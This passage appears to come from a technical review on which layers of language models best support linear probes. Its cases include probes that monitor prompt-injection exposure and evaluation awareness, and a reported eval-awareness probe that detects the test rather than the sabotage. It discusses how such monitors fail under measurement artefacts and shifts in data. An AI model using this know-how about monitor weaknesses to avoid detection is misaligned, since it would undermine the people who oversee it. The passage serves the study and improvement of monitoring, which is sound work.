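In the other four models, including Kimi-K3, the best layer was later still. Dong and colleagues conclude that the most predictive layer depends on the model and that no single normalised depth works best for all models. They suggest sweeping the layers of each new model on a small calibration set.

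The three Qwen3.5 models are the fairest test of whether the best layer sits at a constant fraction of a model's depth, because they come from one family. The fractions for the 2B and 27B models are almost identical, but the 9B model's differs. Because the 9B model is the middle size, the fraction doesn't rise or fall steadily with size either. Dong and colleagues chose each best layer by its score on the test data and add that the signal usually spans several neighbouring layers, so some of the variation could come from picking the highest of several similar scores.

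In Qwen3-8B, the best layer also depended on the test data. Without retraining, the probes were tested on two new kinds of attack. They did best at layer 34 of 36 on attacks that another language model had rewritten until they succeeded, and at layer 15 on attacks that came with an instruction not to represent the attack internally. Both AUROCs were at least 0.999, so other layers probably did almost as well. In another test, probes trained on English conversations did best on Chinese ones at layer 2, while probes trained on Chinese stayed accurate on English in much later layers.

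The peaks may differ partly because the probes detect different things. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate explanations, such as "prompt-injection risk is present", and measured how closely the model's agreement with each one tracked the probe's score. That example ranked between 3rd and 87th, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the top-ranked explanation was that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond. For Gemma-4-31B, it was that an injected instruction might be influencing the planned response. A probe for the wording of a tool result and a probe for the model's own plan could easily peak at different depths, even when trained on the same label.

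This complicates the third step of the argument. If the probes in two models detect different features, their different peaks don't show that the best layer for a single concept changes between models. But someone building a monitor has only the label to work with, so the rule fails for them whether or not the features are the same.

### Two peaks in one model

A concept may not have a single best layer, because its linear readability can peak more than once across a model's layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found two peaks in Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model.

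Bogdan gave models very short texts, such as "A church and organ", and trained classifiers on every layer to predict a property of the text. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations between two things in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) and *Where meaning lives* (2026) report the same order, from words in earlier layers to more abstract meaning in later ones.

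In the 70B model, four experiments on relations and analogies each had one peak around layers 12 to 16 and another around layers 25 to 33. None of the experiments on the small model had two peaks. In a forum post about the same work, Bogdan wrote that the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which routes each token through only some of its parameters.

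The large model's later peak is at 31% to 41% of its depth, close to the 29% to 43% where relations were most readable in the small model. Its earlier peak is at 15% to 20% of its depth, but the layer numbers are only slightly higher than the small model's. This would fit Wolfram and Schein's suggestion that early processing takes a fixed number of layers while the middle of the network gets longer in deeper models, though a comparison of two models can't establish it.

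Bogdan suggests that large models may move back and forth between levels of abstraction, or run more than one hierarchy in parallel. Information about text much earlier in the prompt becomes easier to read in the layers of the dip. Those layers may therefore be gathering context, and the later peak may be an update that uses it.

Some of the evidence comes from small samples, with 60 word pairs in the relatedness test and 50 analogies in the analogy test. The double peak is clearest in the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Most probes read the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers, so they may show only a shallow dip between the peaks.

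Bogdan's other experiment is more relevant to ordinary probes. When he put about 100 words of filler after the short text and probed the last word of the filler, the same properties were still readable, but in consistently deeper layers. Putting the filler before the text instead hardly changed accuracy. The best layer for a relation therefore depends on how far the information is from the token that the probe reads. This supports the explanation that truth peaks late in Wu and Wei's sweep partly because their probe reads a token several places after the statement.

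### When one share of depth is enough

Plateaus make the fourth step of the argument precise. For a given margin, a single relative depth works for a set of models and concepts if it lies on all of their plateaus, wherever their peaks are.

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, which has nine curves for three concepts in three model families, passes this test easily. With a margin of 0.01, depths from 44% to 56% are on all nine plateaus. The layer halfway through each model scores at most 0.003 below the best. The 70% rule does worse, since at 75% depth the truth probes score 0.011 to 0.021 below their best. The estimate for the halfway layer is slightly optimistic because that layer was chosen after seeing the scores.

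Although Kazei's six targets have different profiles, layer 20 of 28, at 71% of the depth, is the only layer within all six ranges. But the ranges come from the noise in each probe, so they are widest where the data are scarcest. The range for obscure facts covers every layer because there are only 153 questions, and a larger test might shrink it enough to leave no common layer. The range for the cutoff, by contrast, is too narrow. It ends at layer 20 because the accuracy varied by only 0.005 between splits, and a loss that small would hardly affect a monitor.

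Two studies of Qwen3.5-9B, taken together, conflict most clearly with the idea that the best layer sits at a steady share of a model's depth. Sadeghi and Becker found that truth, sentiment and "unknown" were all most readable between layers 16 and 20 of its 32 layers, and much harder to read at layer 4. Dong and colleagues found that exposure to prompt injection was most readable at layer 2. A layer that early would be a bad place for the other three probes, so whether one layer can serve all four concepts depends on how well the injection probe does in the middle of the network. If it loses only 0.01 by layer 16, one layer is enough. If it loses 0.05, its error there could be more than double the error at layer 2, and the model would need probes at two depths.

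## How much of the disagreement comes from measurement

For two sizes of Qwen2.5, two studies put the best layer near opposite ends of the network. Wu and Wei found truth most readable at 65% of the depth in the 14B model and at 70% in the 32B model. Manek found evaluation awareness most readable at 2% and 3%. The concepts are different, so both results could be correct. But the measurements differ in nearly everything else as well:

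| | Wu and Wei | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether a statement is true | Whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| Training data | 100,000 statements | 203 pairs of prompts |
| Test data | 36,000 statements made by the same recipe, about new types of fact | 400 prompts from a separate benchmark |
| Token read in training | Last token | Answer token |
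| Token read in testing | Last token | Average over all tokens |

With this many differences, we can't tell from the two results alone whether the concept or the method moved the peak, but we can estimate how much some of the differences matter.

### An early peak that may contain no context

The best depth in Manek's 14B model, 0.021, is 1/48, which by the paper's definitions is the token embeddings. The averaged score is very simple at this point. If the token v occurs n(v) times in a prompt of T tokens, and e(v) is its embedding, the score is

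s(x) = Σ (n(v) / T) × w·e(v)

The probe gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight and scores a prompt by averaging the weights of its tokens, so shuffling the prompt would not change its score. At most, the probe can detect that test prompts and real ones use different words.

The direction w is a bigger problem. Manek computes it at the answer token, which is a letter such as A or B. At the embedding layer, every prompt that ends in A has the same vector there. Suppose one prompt in each pair ends in A and the other in B, and the evaluation version is the one ending in A in k of the 203 pairs. The difference of means is then

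w = ((2k − 203) / 203) × (e(A) − e(B))

Scaling w to length 1 removes the size of the factor in front. The probe would rank prompts by whether their token embeddings are closer to the embedding of "A" or "B", which has nothing to do with tests. The AUROC of 0.754 would have to come from incidental wording differences between the two halves of the benchmark.

The paper's definitions suggest that the layer count starts at 1, but the published depths give one reason to doubt it. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B peak at 27/28, 35/36 and 41/42, each one layer short of the end, and no model peaks at the last layer. That would be a strange coincidence if the count started at 1. If the code counted from 0 instead, these three peaks would be at the last layer, and 1/48 would be the input to the second block, after one round of attention. Manek describes the early peaks as lying in the first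 few blocks. His released code should settle the numbering.

This uncertainty doesn't make the early peaks more convincing. The best vector comes after zero or one block in the 14B model and after one or two in the 32B model. It is hard to see how a model could work out that a whole prompt is a test in so few blocks, so the probes are probably detecting words and short phrases.

A probe can detect a concept in short texts fairly accurately from word counts alone. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed seven models for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their texts are one to three sentences long, and a language model wrote them in pairs, one with the concept and one without. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the averaged embeddings detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last token's embedding was close to 50% accurate, as we'd expect,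 because the last token is often a full stop.

Averaging also beat the last token at most of the later layers, but the gap shrank with depth. Averaging therefore raises the early part of the curve most, which makes the curve flatter and an early peak more likely. Two sweeps of the same model, texts and labels could find different best layers if one uses the average and the other uses the last token.

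Averaging over tokens weakens a concept's signal by an amount that depends on the length of the text. If the concept adds a signal of strength d to k of the T tokens, it moves the average by only kd/T. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested this with stories of 32 sentences, only two of which contained the concept, so by the end of a story the average contained about one sixteenth of the signal. The score of a probe on the last token rose above its threshold at those two sentences and fell back afterwards, but a probe on the running average did not show this pattern.

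Researchers sometimes read a different token from the one they intended. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for spelling, such as a word's last letter. They found that Gemma 2's software pads short prompts on the left, while their code assumed padding on the right and so read the wrong position. Before the fix, Gemma-2-9B seemed to name a word's first letter correctly 10% of the time, but a separate check without padding gave 100%. The error grew with prompt length, and a smaller error of this kind could easily be mistaken for a property of the model family.

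### How far noise can move a peak

A standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, estimates the uncertainty of an AUROC from its value A and the number of positive and negative examples, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For the 14B model in Manek's test, A is 0.754 and there are 200 prompts of each kind. This gives Q₁ = 0.605, Q₂ = 0.648 and a standard error of 0.024, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.80. The same formula gives about 0.002 for an AUROC of 0.9 on Wu and Wei's 36,000 statements. That is optimistic, because the statements come in pairs and share templates, but the truth sweep is clearly much less noisy.

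Differences between layers are better resolved than 0.024 suggests. All layers see the same test prompts, so an unusual prompt tends to mislead neighbouring layers together. If the errors of two layers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

If the scores of two neighbouring layers have a correlation of r = 0.9, which is plausible, the standard error of their difference is 0.011. For distant layers the correlation is probably lower, and with r = 0.3 the standard error is 0.029. A small test can therefore compare layer 30 with layer 31 fairly well, but not with layer 1. The claim that the best layer moves from one end of the network to the other depends on the second comparison. Manek reports only the highest score for each model. If layer 31 of the 14B model scored 0.74, the model's early peak means little,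 but a score of 0.60 there would make the peak hard to dismiss.

Small measurement errors can change which layer looks best even when the model stays the same. The invented ten-layer model from the start had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91 at layers 5 to 9. An error of +0.006 at layer 6 and −0.005 at layer 7 gives 0.936 and 0.935, which moves the peak from 70% of the depth to 60%. If every layer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, layer 7 scores best about 61% of the time, layers 6 and 8 about 17% each, and layer 5 about 3%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, layer 7 scores best only 42% of the time.

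Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness in 35 models had a median depth of 46% and ranged from 3% to 100%. Picking a random layer in each model would give almost the same median and range. If the concept were equally readable at every layer, the best layer would be equally likely to be anywhere, which would produce this kind of spread. The models could still have real peaks at very different depths, but the spread doesn't show that they do.

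Some accuracy curves have two humps, so a small change in their heights can move the peak from one to the other. Acharya and colleagues asked models for a property of a word, such as its last letter, and probed the token just before the answer. Accuracy had a hump at about 10% of the depth, which was similar in models of every size, and rose again past the halfway point, much more in the larger models. In a small model the early hump can be the higher one. As models grow, the later one becomes higher, and the best layer jumps from the first few layers to the second half of the network, although each hump stays roughly where it was.

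In the same data, the onset of the late signal may move earlier in larger models even as the overall peak moves later. On one task, finding a word's most frequent letter, the late signal overtook what was readable at the word itself at a median depth of 77% in the eight smaller models and 59% in the eight larger ones. Acharya and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they probed only 12 layers per model and the other comparisons were not significant.

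The Qwen2.5 peaks for evaluation awareness jump between model sizes instead of shifting gradually, so a natural explanation for them too is that the curves of readability by layer have two humps of similar height. Confirming this would require the full curves, because the published peaks don't show whether there is a second hump.

### Picking the winner on the test data

Most sweeps score every layer on the test data and report the highest score. This score is biased upwards, because the highest-scoring layer is usually one whose score came out too high by chance. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another removes the bias.

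Acharya and colleagues measured the bias by splitting the words into three groups and training the probes on two groups at a time. For each test group, they chose the layer that did best on the other two. The usual method, taking the peak over all layers, gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. The bias was no larger in deeper models, so it couldn't have produced the trends they found with model size.

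These numbers are reassuring, with some reservations. The probes used to choose a layer had partly trained on the test group, so the separation was incomplete. The probes covered 12 layers and about 800 examples per task, and the bias could be larger in a test like Manek's, with 400 prompts and up to 64 layers. The check also covers only the height of the peak, not which layer it falls in. Choosing the layer on separate data gives an unbiased score, but when scores are similar across layers, the choice is still close to random.

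Picking the best layer inflates its score more when the score can only err upwards. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues plot each model's best probe by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, in either direction, so even a useless probe appears to have some skill. On a test with 200 prompts of each kind, the best of 24 useless and independent layers would be about 0.06 from 0.5, and the best of 80 would be about 0.08. Real layers are not independent, so the difference in bias between a shallow and a deep model should be smaller, but it still favours the deeper model, which is usually the larger one.

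### What the probe may be detecting instead

A probe can score well because the words reveal the label, or because the probe memorised the answers. *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for memorisation. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

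Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that in ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. It isn't obvious which layer represents parts of speech better.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used a simpler control. They trained probes with shuffled labels or random input tokens and tested them on the real data, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. This rules out the possibility that the probes produce the concept by themselves. But accuracy would also fall if the original probes relied on telltale words, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between words and labels too.

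Their second control limits the size of the probe, which can also change how the layers rank. A probe in Llama-3-8B with all 4,096 weights detected ambition with 81% accuracy at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15. When they first compressed the activations to 80 dimensions, accuracy was 82% at layer 1 and 80% at layer 15. Layer 15's advantage evidently comes from directions that account for little of the variation in the activations, which a small probe misses.

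To control for telltale words, Acharya and colleagues trained word-only baselines, which see only simple facts about a word, such as its length and which letters it contains. They used the accuracy of the best baseline as a floor for the probes. This control mattered when the task was to count how often a letter occurs in a word. They had drawn equal numbers of examples for each count, but a letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word. A baseline using length alone was therefore right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models, but in 14 after a redesign removed this and two other shortcuts.

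A floor is the same for every layer, so subtracting it can't move a peak, but it shows whether the peak is worth explaining. Manek checks in two ways whether the models have memorised benchmark text, but not whether certain words give away the label. An obvious addition would be to test a classifier given only the words of the 400 prompts. If it also reached about 0.75, the early peaks in the larger Qwen models would need no further explanation.

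Poor separation of training and test data can produce a very similar early peak. Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words in an early version of their experiment and split the examples at random, so the same words appeared in training and testing. Their probe for a word's most frequent letter in Qwen3-8B reached perfect accuracy, peaking at layer 2 of 36. When they kept the test words out of training, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the baseline of 0.309. With 6,000 words it was 0.845, against a baseline of 0.256. The runs differ in other ways too, but the likely explanation is that the first probe memorised which letter goes with which word, and a word's identity is easiest to read near the input.

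### Why truth has peaked at 38% and at 64% to 80%

The results for truth, 38% of the depth in Llama models and 64% to 80% in Qwen2.5, partly measure different quantities. Marks and Tegmark's 38% is not the peak of a probe curve, and Wu and Wei's probe reads a later token, which probably moves its peaks deeper.

The difficulty of the statements probably also matters. Marks and Tegmark's city statements are so easy that almost any layer after the first quarter of Llama-2-13B is a good choice, so 38% and 70% don't conflict. Probes make more errors on Wu and Wei's pairs, so differences between layers can show up. Probes did best on Jin and colleagues' harder factual claims about halfway through the same Llama model. That fits this explanation only loosely, because it is still well short of 64%.

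The number of labels could add to the gap, but this part is conjecture. Wu and Wei describe how the error of a truth probe falls as the number of labels D grows:

E(D) = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

F is the lowest error the probe can reach, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes it halfway there from guessing. They fitted this law to whole models, using a probe that reads every layer. But suppose that it also holds for single layers, and that an earlier layer represents truth along a prominent direction that a probe finds quickly, while a later layer has a better direction that takes more data to find. Here are the errors for two invented layers of this kind:

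| Labels | Earlier layer (F = 0.10, D₀ = 200) | Later layer (F = 0.05, D₀ = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.425 |
| 10,000 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| 100,000 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

The earlier layer is best up to about 38,000 labels, and the later one is best after that. The early studies of truth used far fewer labelled statements than Wu and Wei's 100,000, so they would have found the earlier layer to be best. The results for small probes in Llama-3-8B are consistent with this, because a middle layer's advantage depended on directions that account for little of the variation. But Wu and Wei swept the layers at a single label count, so their data can't show a switch. Repeating the sweep with 1,000 labels would test for one.

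Label counts could also create a false trend with model size. For truth probes, Wu and Wei found that D₀ was 8,200 in the 0.5B model and only 240 in the 72B model. With Manek's 406 training prompts, a truth probe would get 5% of the way from guessing to its lowest error in the 0.5B model, and 63% in the 72B model. A difference-of-means probe for another concept may need fewer labels. Even so, the best layer found for a small model is likely to be less reliable than the one found for a large model when both probes are trained on the same small dataset.

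### When the test differs from the training data

Odonnat and colleagues measured how the best depth changes when the test data differ from the training data, but only in vision models. They trained linear probes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on versions of the images with added noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. Across 15 models, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. They chose the best depth by test accuracy and let the probe read from any of eight places within a layer, so some of the movement could come from switching between these places.

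The LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a similar result for evaluation awareness. On prompts like those in the training data, the probe at layer 24 had an AUROC of about 0.99. On prompts that presented the test in a new way, its AUROC fell to 0.635, which was within the range expected from chance, while probes at layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.910, 0.898 and 0.865. The post attributes the drop to the late probe having learned features specific to the training prompts.

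A change of data between training and testing could be one reason Manek's larger models peak so early. His training and test prompts come from different sources, so a late layer that fits the training prompts closely may transfer poorly. Wu and Wei use the same format for both, and truth peaks late. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B face the same change of data and peak at the end of the network. The change would have to affect late layers more in larger models. Also, the layers that did well on the new prompts in the forum post were 8 to 14, not the first or second layer, where Manek's larger models peak.

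### A design that would settle it

A better experiment would probe truth and evaluation awareness in the same models with the same method. The data for both concepts should be pairs that differ in as few words as possible, with no word much more common on one side. Each layer, counting the embeddings as layer 0, would get one probe on the last token and one on the average over tokens. If the best layers for the two concepts in Qwen2.5-14B were close together, most of the gap between 65% and 2% depth would have come from measurement. If the evaluation-awareness probes still peaked in the first two layers and clearly beat a word-only classifier, the difference in depth would be real.

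The test needs far more than 400 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.005 between neighbouring layers requires a standard error of about 0.0025 for that difference. With an AUROC of 0.754 and a correlation of 0.9 between the layers' errors, the formulas above give about 3,700 prompts of each kind, more than 18 times as many as Manek had. The training set should grow in steps, for example from 1,000 to 100,000 labels, until the best layer stops changing. One part of the data would be used to train the probes, a second to choose the layer, and a third to score it. A fourth, in a format absent from the training data, would show whether the chosen layer still works in that format.

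Researchers who report a best layer should also report an interval for it. They can resample the test prompts with replacement, score every layer on the same resample, and record which layer scores best. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of best layers that accounts for errors the layers share. Publishing the full curve of scores by layer would also show plateaus and second peaks.

The main limit on testing for an effect of model size is that few model families come in many sizes. Among the generations that Wu and Wei probed, only Qwen2.5 (seven sizes), Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 (four each) have at least four conventional base models. Three families as well covered as Qwen2.5 would cut the standard error of the drift in the truth sweep from 0.9 to about 0.5 percentage points per doubling of model size, barely enough to distinguish a drift of 1.2 points from zero. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4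 have only four sizes each, so detecting that drift would require locating the peaks more precisely.

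## Why readability falls before the output, and what deeper models do with extra layers

In all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, truth was harder to read at the last layer than at an earlier one. Measurement choices can move a peak, but they don't easily explain this drop. It is surprising because each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, so we might expect a probe at the last layer to do at least as well. The usual explanation is that early layers put words in context, middle layers hold features useful for many possible continuations, and late layers turn the vector into a prediction of just the next token. Experiments support each step, but the link between these steps and probe scores is mostly a hypothesis. If it holds, the best layer in a deeper model depends on which step gets the extra layers.

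### Early layers put words in context

At the input, a token's vector contains little more than which token it is. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked how predictions change across layers using a "tuned lens", a linear map for each layer that translates its activations into a prediction of the next token. They gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer.

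The common words may come from the lens rather than the model, because a lens trained to match the final prediction does best by defaulting to common words when the vector contains little information. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations to check that their results reflect what the early layers contain. Either way, a first-layer vector contains little context.

Another sign that the vectors have incorporated context is that those for different texts spread out over more dimensions. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured this in five models with 32 layers and roughly 7 billion parameters each. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions along which the vectors vary locally, from the last-token activations for thousands of 20-token snippets.

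The estimate compares the distances from a point to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a surface with d dimensions, the number within radius r grows as r^d, so the radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to enclose twice as many neighbours. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so the ratio of the two distances gives an estimate of d.

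In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 (roughly 20% to 63% of the depth). In OPT-6.7B this phase came later, from layer 17 to layer 23. When the words were shuffled, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the rise seems to depend on processing meaningful text. Probes for syntax and meaning, and linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxicity, did poorly before the peak and reasonably well from about the peak onwards. These results are the best evidence that the rise in readability reflects a stage of processing, but the models all had the same depth. Cheng and colleagues also found that the phase started earlier in models that predicted text better, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

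Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divide the layers into four stages: detokenisation (joining word pieces), feature engineering (building features), prediction ensembling (combining predictions) and residual sharpening (narrowing them down). They found that models are sensitive to skipping early or late layers but tolerate skipping middle ones. According to Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, part of the evidence for the stages is that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth. They point out that this decline might instead mean that attention is reaching further back or spreading over more tokens.

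### Middle layers hold what later words need

Attention gives a reason to expect general features in the middle layers. Attention at layer 20 reads the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering layer 20, so whatever layer 10 writes for one token is available to every later layer at every later token. No attention step reads what the last layer writes, which only affects the prediction of the next token. Training therefore rewards early and middle layers for features that could help predict many later words, but rewards the last layer only for helping predict the next word.

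Csordás and colleagues tested how far models follow this incentive, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They ran maths word problems through the model and then repeated the run with one layer skipped for all tokens up to a chosen position. At the tokens after that position, they measured how much the updates of the later layers changed:

relative change at layer ℓ = ‖u(ℓ) − u′(ℓ)‖ / ‖u(ℓ)‖

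Here u(ℓ) is the normal update and u′(ℓ) is the update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Skipping a layer in the first half had a much larger effect. When the skip also applied to the current token, the late layers mattered about as much for its prediction as the early ones. So the second half is useful mostly for the prediction at the current token.

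The measurement is the largest effect across ten problems, which makes the near-absence of effects from late layers more convincing. It does not identify the features computed in the first half of the layers. Later tokens could rely on those features even if none of them represents truth or sentiment.

### The gain from reading a middle layer

*Layer by Layer* (2025) provides the broadest evidence that middle layers are better for general use. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested the activations of every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which evaluates vectors that represent whole texts. Ten tasks are classification, such as identifying the purpose of a banking query or detecting toxic comments. Nine rate how similar two sentences are, six cluster texts by topic, four rank candidate texts, and three test whether two texts are paraphrases or duplicates.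 The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent update.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), also used 32 MTEB tasks and found a gain of at least 2% in each of the three architectures it tested.

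The larger figure probably overstates how much a linear probe would gain. Only the ten classification tasks train a classifier on the activations. The other 22 mostly compare distances between vectors, and a few very large dimensions in the last layer can distort those distances while leaving the information available to a trained probe. The best layer was also chosen after the scores were known, although averaging over tasks limits that bias.

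*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to 31 models and 30 MTEB tasks, and finds differences between architectures and between tasks that aren't visible from the final layer alone.

Skean and colleagues then looked for properties of the activations that could explain the gain. Most of their measures build on matrix-based entropy. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix Z, compute K = ZZᵀ, and divide each eigenvalue of K by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The version they mostly use is

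S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With ten equal shares, S is ln 10, or 2.30. If one share is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each, S is 0.50, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. They used seven measures:

| Measure | What it captures at a layer |
|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | S for the tokens within one prompt |
| Dataset entropy | S for the average vectors of many prompts |
| Effective rank | Roughly how many directions the vectors fill |
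| Curvature | Average angle between one token-to-token step and the next |
| InfoNCE | Loss for matching two corrupted copies of a prompt among other prompts (lower is better) |
| LiDAR | How far apart prompts are, relative to the scatter among corrupted copies of each |
| DiME | How much better true pairs of corrupted copies match than random pairs |

Curvature is the angle between neighbouring steps, averaged over the prompt. If v(k) is the step from token k to token k + 1, this angle is arccos(v(k+1)·v(k) / (‖v(k+1)‖ ‖v(k)‖)). The corrupted copies contain random typing errors and split words.

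In Pythia-410M, all the measures correlated strongly with task scores across layers, with DiME, curvature and InfoNCE among the strongest. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model has only 24 layers and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will tend to correlate. LiDAR is also hard to fit into the explanation. It was lowest in the middle layers, but a high value means that corrupted copies of a prompt stay together, which should be good for a representation.

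One of the theorems behind the framework also looks wrong. Skean and colleagues claim that effective rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values of Z, is never larger than e^S, where S is the entropy of the eigenvalues of K. Singular values of 2 and 1 have normalised shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which give an effective rank of 1.89. The corresponding eigenvalues are 4 and 1, which give e^S = 1.65. The inequality is therefore reversed, though the measured gains on the 32 tasks don't depend on it.

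### Compression and expansion in the same layers

Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a pattern they call a compression valley. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. It also deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the first phase of training. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters. *Does Representation Matter?* found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and scores on a knowledge test, meaning that lower entropy tended to accompany better scores.

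This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that activations take up more dimensions in the middle layers. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, whereas their intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of different texts, and the words of a text can become more alike while the texts become easier to tell apart. The spread between texts is more relevant to a last-token probe.

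A compression valley could also come from a single token. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are at right angles and equally long, so that S = ln 100, or 4.6. If one vector becomes 50 times longer, its share of the total squared length rises to 0.96 and S falls to 0.34, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged. An attention sink is a token, often the first, on which many attention heads put most of their weight. It could cause this drop if its vector is very long. The formula doesn't rescale the vectors to equal length, so we can't rule this out from S alone. If this is the cause, the valley is weak evidence about how the model represents meaning.

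### Late layers turn towards the next token

Several experiments show that later layers shift towards producing the output. Csordás and colleagues applied the model's final output step to intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the predictions began to approach the final ones near the middle of the network, at about the depth where skipping a layer stopped affecting later tokens.

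Gupta and colleagues found a similar change by intervening on Pythia-6.9B. They ran the model on a sentiment question, saved the activation at the answer position, and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in the early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. In later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative", so the last-token vector already contained an answer to the sentiment question by then.

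Training to predict the next item seems to contribute to the late fall in readability. When Skean and colleagues probed five vision models for the objects in photographs, accuracy rose through the final layer in four of them. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. However, BERT also did better at intermediate layers, and it was trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. Any kind of word prediction may be enough to cause the fall, and one autoregressive vision model is weak evidence for a general rule.

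None of these results explains how a concept can become harder to read when layers only add vectors to the residual stream. Layers could cancel earlier information by adding its opposite. To look for this, Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream. A negative value means that the update opposes what is already there. In Llama-3.1-70B, most of the negative values were in the first half, and around the middle the updates turned positive and began to strengthen the stream's existing contents. So large-scale erasure happens mostly before the layers where readability falls. An average over the whole vector could still hide a small erasure along one direction, such as truth.

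Another possibility is that late layers drown the concept out. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements are normally distributed with the same spread σ, and their means are δ apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 2σ, the AUROC is 0.921. If late layers add unrelated variation along the probe's direction with a spread of σ/2, the total spread becomes 1.12σ and the AUROC falls to 0.897. Nothing about truth has disappeared. That loss is close to the 0.02 that Sadeghi and Becker found for truth between the middle layers and 88% of the depth. A new probe at the late layer could tilt away from some of the added variation, but only where the variation extends into other directions and the training set is large enough.

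This account predicts that a concept's readability falls more if the concept shares directions with next-word prediction. Palit and colleagues partly tested this in Gemma-2-2B by identifying the features behind each probe's score and those behind the next token. Removing features that mattered only to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases but barely changed the probe scores. The toxicity score, for example, went from 102.5 to 101.8. Removing the features that served both purposes cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 36.5 and the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9.

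So truthfulness depended more on shared features, and we would expect its readability to fall more in the late layers. Llama-2-13B fits this expectation: accuracy on varied facts fell between the middle and the end, while accuracy on hate speech stayed almost flat. But the two results come from different models and datasets, and none of these studies tracked the shared features from the peak to the output.

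### Where the extra layers go

Extra layers do help. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard, and the deeper ones generally scored higher, even after statistical controls for other aspects of scale. The extra layers could change the position p of the best layer in a model with L layers in at least three ways:

| What the extra layers do | Best layer p | Share of depth |
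|---|---|---|
| Spread the same work over smaller steps | sL | Constant, at s |
| Add refinement after the peak | f | Falls, as f/L |
| Add work before the peak, with c layers left for the output | L − c | Rises, as 1 − c/L |

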